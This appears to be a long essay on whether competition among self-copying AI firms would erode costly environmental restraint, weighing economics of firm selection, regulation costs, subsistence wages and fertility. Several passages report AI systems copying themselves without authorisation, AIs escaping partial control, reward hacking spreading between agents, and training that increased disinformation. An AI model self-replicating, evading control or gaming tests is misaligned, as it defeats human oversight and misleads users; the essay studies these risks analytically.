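In July 2026 the same journal published a short commentary by Boudry and *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). *Reply to Boudry* argues that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behavior and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which models made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. These abilities could allow evolution to begin, even though evolution didn't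 produce them.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing animals by looks and behavior while knowing nothing about genetics. He also objects to regulating based only on worst cases, since delaying a useful technology does harm too. But he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how close we are to such agents, and much less about whether they would be dangerous.

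### How well copying preserves restraint

According to Boudry and Friederich, the raw error rate in copying DNA is about one in 100,000 units, and proofreading and repair reduce it to at most about one in 10 billion in complex cells. Computers can copy even more accurately. If accidental errors nearly vanish, as Bostrom expected, a restrained firm's copies will stay restrained until somebody changes them.

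However, exact copying does nothing to stop a rival firm with a different design. It even helps an unrestrained rival, because that rival's copies will reliably be unrestrained too.

Accurate copying also doesn't stop owners from removing restraint. An owner who wants faster growth can delete the instruction to cool waste water, and later copies will preserve the deletion. Suppose c is 1 percent and restrained firms start with half the economy. With perfect inheritance, they still hold 42 percent after 44 doublings. If owners also remove restraint from 1 percent of restrained firms during each doubling, the share falls to about 27 percent, so when c is this small, even a low rate of removal reduces the share more than selection does.

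Editing can also restore restraint. Suppose that during each doubling, 1 percent of restrained firms drop restraint and 1 percent of unrestrained firms adopt it. Even at c = 10 percent, the restrained share then settles at about 12 percent. Poor inheritance can therefore keep restraint from dying out, provided that somebody keeps restoring it. Human owners might do so out of concern for their own air and water, or because a law requires it.

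For this to work, people would have to notice when restraint disappears. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) proposes testing single versions, repeating safety tests after each accepted update, and following changes down a lineage into successor systems. It also proposes tracking the fraction of a population that exceeds a set level of risk. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memories and other inherited parts, and would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. A firm under those rules could hardly copy itself without human approval.

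Müller and colleagues go further and want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete, because partial control selects for AIs that can escape it. Antibiotics that kill most of the bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, an authority that shut down 99 percent of unauthorized AI copies would leave the 1 percent that were best at hiding.

Boudry accepts the comparison and thinks some AIs will probably go feral sooner or later. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AIs hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, but unlike parasites, which need their hosts, AI firms may eventually not need humans. Boudry also notes early humans as an exception, because they drove many large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would do less harm because they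 would have to compete with benign ones. If restraint puts the benign ones at a disadvantage, as in the race on the river, the obedient AIs would have to win while they still had most of the resources.

Central control would avoid that race, but it would protect habitability only if the rules covered it. An authority that licensed every copy could make environmental restraint a condition of the license, and descendants would then be restrained because the law required it. If the license required only obedience and good security, a firm that met those conditions could keep licensing new copies even if it heated the river.

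## How strongly competition selects among companies and AI agents today

Small differences in cost between human companies usually affect their growth, but only weakly, and the measured cost of environmental rules is small. AI agents can abandon a rule much faster than markets could select against it, but in experiments so far they have done this by copying each other's behavior, not by outgrowing each other.

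### Productivity and market share

If markets followed the replicator equation, in which a type gains share by growing faster than average, productive companies would steadily take over their industries. They could undercut their rivals' prices, or earn higher profits and invest them in expansion.

The second route seems to fail at the step from profit to growth. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection*, followed Italian and French manufacturers from around 1990 to 2004. The more productive firms earned persistently higher profits, but neither productivity nor profit strongly predicted which firms would grow. Coad, in *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, tracked 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Higher past profits led to faster growth in sales and employment but slower growth in value added, which is sales minus the cost of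 bought-in inputs.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, ran two tests on 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the UK and the US. The first test splits the growth of an industry's productivity into two sums:

ΔΠ = Σ s̄ᵢ·Δπᵢ + Σ Δsᵢ·π̄ᵢ

Here πᵢ is the productivity of firm i, sᵢ is its share of the industry's workers, Δ is the change from one year to the next, and a bar means the average of the two years. The first sum is the gain from firms becoming more productive. The second is the gain from workers moving to more productive firms, which is what selection should produce. In the median industry, the second sum contributed 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the US and 6 percent in the UK. In Germany it contributed −1 percent, because workers moved slightly toward less productive firms.

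The second test measured the share of variation in sales growth that productivity could account for. The median share was between 14 and 19 percent, depending on the country. Bottazzi and colleagues had found 3 to 5 percent with a method that left out each firm's average productivity.

Nearly all of the 14 to 19 percent came from changes in productivity. Firms that had recently become more productive tended to grow, but firms that had long been more productive grew hardly any faster than the rest. This favors restraint, because a recurring cooling bill keeps productivity lower but doesn't make it fall further each year. Judging by these firms, buying chillers might slow a company's growth only at first, after which it would grow about as fast as before. The restraint cost, c, would then be close to zero.

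Selection looks stronger in US census data. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, compared average manufacturing plants with plants whose productivity was one standard deviation above their industry's average. In older firms outside high tech, employment grew about 5 percentage points a year faster at the more productive plants. In young high-tech firms the gap was 13 points in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s and 9 in the 2000s. Selection may look stronger here partly because these figures count a closure as a loss of all the plant's workers and don't separate a long-standing productivity lead from a recent gain.

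The two sets of results can be reconciled. Productivity can explain little of the variation in growth and still determine the outcome in the long run, because a constant disadvantage accumulates over many years while luck tends to average out.

Selection may also look weak partly because studies measure the productivity of individual firms rather than of their supply chains. An inefficient manufacturer can grow because it has excellent suppliers. In *Market Selection in Global Value Chains*, Mundt, Cantner and colleagues (2021) calculated the productivity of whole supply chains, using data on 56 sectors in 43 countries. Chain productivity predicted growth better than the productivity of the final producer alone. If AI firms are similar, a data center that cools its waste water might keep its market share by buying chips from a factory that doesn't, and selection would then favor supply chains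 that limit environmental damage only where doing so is cheap.

How far this applies to AI firms depends on why human companies don't turn profit into growth. Owners take dividends, and managers can supervise only so many people. Decker and colleagues attribute the weaker selection since 2000 to rising frictions, meaning anything that makes it costly for a business to change its size. An AI firm that spends all its profit on copies of itself pays no dividends and needs no new managers. Weak selection among human companies is therefore decent evidence about the present economy, but relying on it to predict an economy of self-copying firms would be risky.

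### What environmental rules cost companies

US air-quality law is stricter in counties that fail federal standards, so plants there compete with plants elsewhere that face looser rules. This is close to an experiment on restraint. Greenstone, List and Syverson used nearly 1.2 million plant observations from 1972 to 1993 in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*. Among polluting plants that survived, stricter rules were associated with a drop of about 2.6 percent in total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labor, capital and materials.

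*Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Picker, 2013) reports that Greenstone and colleagues put the productivity loss from regulation at 4.8 percent. This is about $21 billion a year, or 8.8 percent of the manufacturing sector's profits. The estimate accounts for plants that the rules drove out of business and for price increases caused by regulation, which can make a plant's output look larger than it is. Ozone rules had especially large costs, while carbon monoxide rules appeared to raise productivity, mainly at refineries.

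Combining this loss with the growth gaps from Decker and colleagues gives a rough speed of selection. Suppose for illustration that one standard deviation of productivity, about 45 percent more output from the same inputs, adds 5 percentage points to annual growth. A 4.8 percent productivity loss would then reduce annual growth by about 0.7 points, and the regulated plants would shrink by half relative to their rivals about once a century. If firms instead put all their profit into growth, losing 8.8 percent of profit would mean a c of about 9 percent, and the same halving would take 11 doublings, or 11 years for AI firms that doubled every year. The true c for the regulated plants would be higher, because they bore the cost while the 8.8 percent is a share of the whole sector's profits.

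Most other studies find smaller effects. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) review the literature in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and conclude that regulation can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. They find that these effects are small compared with general trends in production. Deixelberger (2026) studied EU firms from 2013 to 2022 and found small effects on productivity that were often statistically insignificant and varied with the state of the economy.

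Europe's carbon market is an encouraging case. *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compares French manufacturers inside the market with similar ones outside it. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the regulated firms cut carbon dioxide emissions by 14 percent in the first phase and 16 percent in the second, with no detectable loss of jobs or output. The think tank Bruegel also describes the market's early effects on competitiveness as generally modest, but notes that free emission permits partly explain productivity gains in Norwegian manufacturing. Those permits are worth money, so firms that received them don't clearly show how firms fare when they pay for restraint.

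Competition can select among firms even when a policy's average effect is small, because selection depends on differences between firms. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found that climate policies had little effect on overall employment, investment and productivity but could still create winners and losers among firms.

The bigger problem is that the rules in these studies were fairly lenient. *A review of the empirical literature combining economic and environmental performance data*, an OECD working paper, finds that regulation tends to help the environment without weakening businesses, but warns that the evidence covers only a handful of rules that were not extremely strict. Cutting emissions by 16 percent is much easier than keeping a planet cool while the economy doubles ten times. The measured costs are therefore probably closer to a lower bound for AI firms than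 to a best estimate.

#### Whether restraint can pay for itself

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules often make companies more competitive by pushing them to find better ways of working. If this were generally true, c would be zero or negative and restraint would spread without help. The OECD calls the evidence so far inconclusive. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 58 papers and found that regulation generally increases green innovation. This doesn't show that regulation makes companies more competitive, because a company can invent a better chiller and still earn less than a rival that uses no chiller.

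Even if Porter was right about many cases, firms that care only about growth would also adopt any profitable form of restraint once they discovered it. The selection argument applies to protection that remains unprofitable after everyone has found the savings, and humans may need a lot of that protection.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to study how it spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests. Agents could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

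Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' submissions, in which an automatic checker had labeled each one accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

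Cheating spread here by imitation rather than reproduction. All the agents in the networks used the same model with fixed weights, and cheating didn't give an agent any extra copies. The population changed because individual agents changed their behavior, whereas no data center on the river ever changed its behavior. Imitation can also be much faster than reproduction. It nearly tripled the share of cheaters in three rounds, while a 1 percent difference in growth would need more than 100 doublings to do the same.

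The effect nearly vanished in one experiment that came closer to inheritance. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 percent of new problems, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Selection can have little effect on a habit that ends with the conversation, although a firm could make the habit permanent by writing it into its code.

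Two other results bear on how a society might enforce restraint. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record used one. Publicly punishing a polluter might similarly teach other firms how to save money. Warnings worked better. When honest agents in the networks warned their neighbors about the faulty test, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

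The experiments probably overstate how readily firms would drop environmental restraint, because honest agents could not pass the test, whereas a restrained firm still earns a profit and only grows more slowly. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But if only some firms ran on models that never copy a profitable violation, violations would spread by imitation only among the other firms, and ordinary selection would then act on the difference between the two groups.

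### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), competition changed the models themselves. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. The table shows results for a training variant in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

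| Model and task | Win rate against its untrained version | Harmful behavior | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
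| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou report the last row as a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, which is correct but sounds worse than a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. When populist rhetoric and encouraging unsafe acts are also counted, harm increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behavior, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The gains held up in the one case that El and Zou checked outside the simulation, where people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent).

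This is a kind of selection, since the winning texts shape the next version of the model. It resembles breeding more than natural selection, because the audience picks the winners and researchers control the training. The audience chose messages for their appeal and got slightly more false ones as a side effect. Customers who choose the cheapest computing could likewise remove environmental restraint without knowing it was there.

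It is less clear that deception increased because it helped win sales. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40 percent more likely to misrepresent the product but won almost no additional sales, so some of the harm may come from the training itself rather than from any competitive advantage. That would still be bad for honesty, but it wouldn't show that competition rewards dishonesty, which is the claim that matters for restraint.

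### AI agents that share a resource

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, puts language-model agents in Hardin's situation. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the agents take 10 tons each, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so they can continue forever. If they take much more, the stock soon collapses.

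Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the best kept the resource from collapsing for the full year in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The models failed largely because they didn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. They did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and worse when they couldn't talk to each other. Today's models are much better at this kind of reasoning, so the survival rates are out of date.

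Better reasoning might not preserve habitability, though. All the agents in GovSim need the fish, so they have a selfish reason to limit their catch. AI firms may have no such reason to limit environmental damage. A greedy agent in GovSim also can't use its larger catch to make copies of itself. A closer test would let agents buy copies of themselves with their catch and have them damage something that only outsiders need.

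### Rival AI companies and common limits

AI companies already face similar competitive pressure on their own safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy on dangerous capabilities so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public announcement, but the change makes its restraint depend partly on what less careful rivals do.

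By November 2026 the leaders of two rival companies were asking for limits that would bind everyone, an approach close to Hardin's mutual coercion. "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2," by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

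Under one part of Amodei's plan, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If each generation of models otherwise took a year, for example, a company that waited alone would advance 14 to 20 percent more slowly than its rivals, which is a large disadvantage. A company might therefore prefer a law that made every company wait, so that none would lose ground to the others.

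The proposals are weak evidence that such limits will be adopted, since a company can call for common rules while continuing to race. They also concern AI systems' capabilities rather than their heat output or land use. But they show that rivals can recognize this kind of trap while they are in it.

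## Why copyable workers could bring back a subsistence economy

French manufacturers in Europe's carbon market cut their emissions by about 15 percent, which they could afford because they earned more than they needed to stay in business. If workers become software, competition could remove that surplus. Anyone who can copy a worker in hours will keep making copies as long as one more copy earns more than it costs to run, and the extra copies push the wage down toward that cost. A firm that spends all its income on running costs has nothing left for environmental measures such as chillers. But part of the lost surplus goes to the owners of the land and energy the copies need, so environmental restraint could survive if those owners pay for it.

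### Copying until the wage equals the running cost

Hanson explained the mechanism to Gizmodo as ordinary supply and demand. The wage for a job falls until it just covers the hardware and power for one worker, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job.

Suppose 1,000 engineers design cooling systems for $60 an hour, and employers would hire four times as many at half the wage. Several companies then train AI systems to do the same work. Each copy needs hardware and electricity that cost $2 an hour, so the first copies each earn their owners a surplus of $58 an hour, and the owners order more.

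| Workers | Hourly wage | Surplus over running cost | Share of the surplus taken by a 5-cent restraint bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60.00 | $58.00 | 0.09% |
| 4,000 | $30.00 | $28.00 | 0.2% |
| 64,000 | $7.50 | $5.50 | 0.9% |
| 256,000 | $3.75 | $1.75 | 2.9% |
| 900,000 | $2.00 | none | more than all of it |

Copying stops at about 900,000 workers, when a human engineer who does the same work as one copy also earns $2 an hour. Training costs hardly matter at this scale. If a system costs $10 million to train and 100,000 copies each work 8,000 hours before it becomes obsolete, training adds about a cent an hour. Cheaper hardware doesn't help the workers for long. If the running cost fell to $1, copying would resume until 3.6 million workers earned $1 each.

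The last column assumes that cooling the waste water properly costs 5 cents for every hour a copy works. If firms put their whole surplus into growth, this column shows the restraint cost, c. It starts below a tenth of a percent and reaches 100 percent when the wage falls to $2.05. A low c measured among today's companies is therefore poor evidence about c in a crowded market of copies.

The result also depends on competition between suppliers. If one company owned the only AI system that could do the job, it would earn the most by stopping at 225,000 copies and charging $4 an hour. It could then easily afford the 5 cents.

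### Hanson's contract lawyer

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) applied this reasoning to uploads, software copies of particular human brains that Hanson later called emulations, or ems. In its example, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who has become an upload. The copy would start without her possessions or job, and perhaps in debt for its own computer and body. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to find its life worth living.

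Most uploads might refuse such an offer, but that makes little difference as long as a few accept and those who accept are too numerous to conspire to keep wages high. They keep making copies until the wage for contract lawyers is close to the lowest that any of them will take. Many of the original lawyers lose their work even though there are more lawyers than before, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the profession.

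At this stage the wage depends on the least that person will accept, which could be well above the cost of hardware. Hanson expected selection to close most of this gap. People who value life even when it is hard leave the most copies, and investors speed this up by lending to them first because they are the most likely to repay. AI firms might skip this stage, since a developer can train a system to accept any job that covers its running cost.

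Hanson expected the lineages that last to be those that earn the highest long-term return on everything they buy, including leisure, so he didn't expect the winners to be as poor as possible. Uploads who copy themselves wildly because they like the company become numerous for a while, but they lose out in the long run, as do uploads who are shy about copying. Selection eliminates what Hanson calls "frills," meaning consumption that doesn't contribute its share to long-term productivity. By this standard, a rest that prevents mistakes would survive, as would a chiller that makes the firm's own machines last longer, but cooling a river for the people downstream would be a frill.

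Hanson (2016) roughly estimates in *The Age of Em* that almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities once ems made from about 1,000 humans, with about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, compete for jobs. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience, although in virtual reality they need not feel hunger or pain. Hanson adds, in a passage reprinted by Econlib, that talent would stop earning a premium because the most skilled em is as easy to copy as any other. Employers who now hire few lawyers because of the expense would hire more of them and fewer janitors.

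At a wage of four times the running cost, which is $8 an hour in the example, the 5-cent bill takes less than 1 percent of the surplus. At 1.1 times the running cost, it takes a quarter. Both wages could count as "near subsistence," but restraint might last for a very long time at the higher one.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a 2016 Econlib review that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life, so ems would resemble ordinary people much less than Hanson supposes. If so, workers would be unlikely to object to a hot river, and any restraint would have to come from their employers. Hanson's book assumes that ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. AI has advanced much faster than that, but the wage argument requires only that workers be cheap to copy.

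### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom describes two possible futures in which minds that give up leisure, or even consciousness, outcompete minds that keep them.

One possible outcome is "all-work-and-no-fun." People enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship because these tastes once helped their ancestors to reproduce. Nothing guarantees that the same tastes will still be an advantage in an economy of copies. The most successful way of life might be constant drudgery for tiny gains in output. The workers could still be conscious, but they would do little that makes life worth living.

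In the other future, which Bostrom calls the "mindless outsourcers," uploads begin by paying a specialized module to do their arithmetic, and later hire others to choose their words and run their personal lives. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that buy the services. The economy might end up full of intricate, intelligent systems, none of which is conscious. Bostrom concedes that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly a human mind, in which case outsourcing would stop before consciousness disappeared, but he sees no strong reason to count on it.

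Wasteful displays could preserve some of what competition would otherwise remove. A peacock's tail is wasteful, but it shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and much human art and sport may have a similar function. A firm might pay to keep its river cool to show customers that it is rich and reliable. Bostrom doubts that such displays would last. Many of them evolved to attract mates, which copies don't need, and an auditor could verify a firm's finances for less than a display would cost.

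The workers might be happy. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against assuming that an emulation would hate constant work because we would. Hanson thinks being an em would seem good to most ems. But whether the workers enjoy their lives has little bearing on habitability, because they could heat a river just as much either way.

### Slack, and why there is so much of it now

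Slack is income above what survival requires. It pays for leisure, for mistakes, and for any restraint that earns nothing in return. In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argues that people today have an unusual amount of it. Income has so far outgrown population, but it cannot do so indefinitely. If income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Once growth slows, any group that keeps multiplying will catch up with it, unless a strong central authority prevents this. (Falling birth rates are the obvious objection.)

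Hanson writes that "larger buffers of wealth" let people act on false beliefs and still live long, happy lives. He adds that humans evolved to spend more on charity and morals in good times, when survival is less pressing. Environmental protection that doesn't pay for itself is probably another thing people spend more on in good times. If Hanson is right, we should expect less environmental restraint in most of the future than we see now, even if nobody's values change.

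Past Malthusian predictions have a bad record. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) grants that Malthus's conclusion follows if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and enough time passes, but questions these premises. Copyable workers would fit the population premise far better than humans have. The resource premise is weaker, because firms can build more chips and power plants as well as more workers. Wages need not fall while chips and power keep pace with the number of workers, so the outcome depends largely on whether the supply of something workers need is fixed.

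### Wages in recent models of full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work and that computing power keeps growing. The amount of a given kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one worker. Once firms use computers for all the work that growth depends on, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. For people who compete directly with AI, the wage equals that value.

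This wage can still be higher than today's. Restrepo imagines workers setting up a zone without AI and working as they did before. In an efficient market, this move could not raise total output, so workers as a group must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they did before AI. But nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computers. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. All human brains together perform at most about 10^28, so wages would make up less than a trillionth of a trillionth of income.

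The argument about the zone fails if it has to compete with AI firms for land or energy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds the pessimistic case on exactly this point, with a standard formula for output:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^(1−a−b)

Here A is technology, L is human and AI labor, K is machines and buildings, and W is land, whose supply is fixed. Suppose land earns 10 percent of all income, so that a + b = 0.9. If technology stands still while L and K both double, output rises by a factor of only 2^0.9 and the wage falls by about 7 percent, so ten such doublings would halve it.

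Barnett thinks better technology may offset the decline for many years. It can't do so forever, since productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology can no longer offset the decline, wages would fall toward the energy cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

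Some models predict a wage of zero without adequate support. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) reaches this result by dropping human labor from its formula for output. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) concludes that human wages vanish as AI capital grows, but its expression for the value of an extra worker simplifies to a constant times AI capital raised to the power 1 − ρ, where ρ measures how easily inputs can replace each other. That value rises with AI capital for any ρ between 0 and 1. Without a fixed resource such as land, the mathematics supports a shrinking share of income for workers much better than a shrinking wage.

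Wages may also rise before they fall. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models machines that first raise human wages by making workers more productive, then lower them by taking over jobs. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, describes a similar path, in which wages rise until automation reaches some threshold and then suddenly collapse. Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the economy is 32 percent larger by 2030, and wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are higher.

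### Whether rents could pay for restraint

In the example with land, ten doublings cut the wage in half but multiply output by 512. Land still earns 10 percent of output, so total rent also rises 512-fold. A subsistence economy can therefore have a lot of slack, all of it held by people who own things that nobody can copy.

Suppose a family owns a valley and leases sites only to data centers that cool their waste water. The tenants have no surplus, so they offer less rent to make up for the cost of the chillers. They then do as well as rivals elsewhere that pay full rent and use no chillers. Restraint persists in this case even at subsistence wages, because the family pays for it by accepting lower rent.

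Chips are a less dependable source of income. While they are scarce, their owners can charge far more than the chips cost to make. But factories can make more of them, and competition then pushes the rental price down toward the cost of production. Chips also wear out, and an owner who spends too much on protecting rivers can't afford new chips.

A landowner doesn't face that pressure. A family that gives up some rent from a valley it owns will still own the whole valley the next year, and competitors can't make another one. Owners who reinvest everything will hold a growing share of whatever people can build or buy, but they can't take the valley unless the family sells or loses it.

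Bostrom gives three reasons why people who can afford to protect what they value might still fail to do so, and all three apply to landowners. First, stronger competitors might steal the land or get governments to pass laws in the competitors' favor. Second, the owners' values might change, or their heirs might care less, and a single sale to an unrestrained buyer could be permanent. Third, each owner may leave the expense of protecting land to the others.

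Under the formula for output, if all landowners together kept half their land free of data centers, the rest would become scarcer and more valuable, and their total rent would fall by only about 7 percent. A single small owner who did the same would lose half their rent, and the other owners would gain slightly. Landowners could therefore afford much more restraint under a common rule than without one. Restraint also becomes more expensive as rents rise. After the ten doublings, an owner who keeps a field in wheat gives up 512 times as much rent as before. As Barnett describes, people who live on wages may then be unable to buy food because computers have outbid farms for the land.

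It also matters whether the owners are human. Caplan reports in Econlib that he and Hanson agree that humans could go on consuming well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to cover their upkeep. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) likewise expect most people to prosper on investment income as wages collapse, though they are writing for Mechanize, a company with an interest in automation. Such investors would need a habitable environment and have the money to protect it. People who own nothing except their ability to work would lack that money, and Hanson advised readers in his 1994 paper to diversify their assets for this reason. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns, which would give everyone some money that could be used to protect the environment.

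### Limits on copying

A government could also try to preserve slack by limiting the number of copies. Without a limit, Bostrom argues, a welfare program guaranteeing every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. In the example of the cooling engineers, a cap of 64,000 workers would hold the wage at $7.50 and leave each with a surplus of $5.50 an hour. But if firms had to bid for permits, the price of a permit would rise until it absorbed the $5.50, and a firm that paid for chillers would again be at a disadvantage. The government would collect $352,000 an hour from the permits. Proper cooling for all 64,000 copies would cost $3,200 an hour, less than 1 percent of that. A cap would therefore protect the river only if the government spent some of the revenue on cooling or made cooling a condition of the permit.

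A tax of $5.50 an hour on each copy would have the same effect as the permits. In a 1994 paper, Hanson preferred taxes to bans, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose from uploading. He noted that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidizing the kinds of minds we value, so that outsourcing continues only where it is most useful.

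Both remedies give firms a reason to cheat, since every hidden copy would earn an extra $5.50 an hour. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could prevent unlimited copying, but it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. A country that acted alone would also lose business to countries with cheaper workers. Land rents are easier to tax, because owners can't hide land or move it abroad. A country could use the revenue to keep its rivers cool even if its neighbors did nothing, but this would do little about heat and pollution from elsewhere.

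## The fall in human birth rates as a challenge to Malthusian predictions

Malthus expected people to raise more children whenever wages rose above subsistence. Wages have since risen far above it, and people have fewer children than ever. If humans had fewer children as they grew richer, perhaps AI firms could also stop copying themselves while they still had a surplus, and keep paying for chillers. How reassuring this is depends on why birth rates fell and whether natural selection will eventually raise them again.

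### Birth rates today

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she went through her childbearing years at a given year's birth rates for each age. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, and *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) puts the figure for the whole world closer to 2.2. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a world rate of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think that humanity has probably dropped below replacement as of 2026, and that no war or pandemic ever caused such a drop.

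Many countries that were already below replacement in 2010 have kept falling, according to Fernández-Villaverde and Guner:

| Country | Fertility rate in 2010 | Fertility rate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.02 | 1.64 |
| Sweden | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.28 |
| Chile | 1.84 | 1.17 |
| China | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| South Korea | 1.23 | 0.72 |

South Korea's fertility rate recovered slightly to 0.8 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). Japan's fell to a record low of 1.14 that year, according to Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. World population is still growing because the large generations of the past are still having children. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to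 peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does.

### Why richer people had fewer children

Demographers call the shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition. Death rates usually fall before birth rates, so the population grows quickly in between. World population growth peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the early 1960s and is now below 1 percent. Malthus was right that better living conditions would make the population surge, but the surge ended because births fell, while incomes kept rising.

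Economists have several explanations for the fall in birth rates, and more than one may be right. Parents need fewer births if fewer of their children die. When wages rise, parents give up more pay for each hour they spend on childcare. Parents may also choose to educate two children well instead of raising five, especially where schooling leads to better jobs. Contraception makes it easier to have fewer children.

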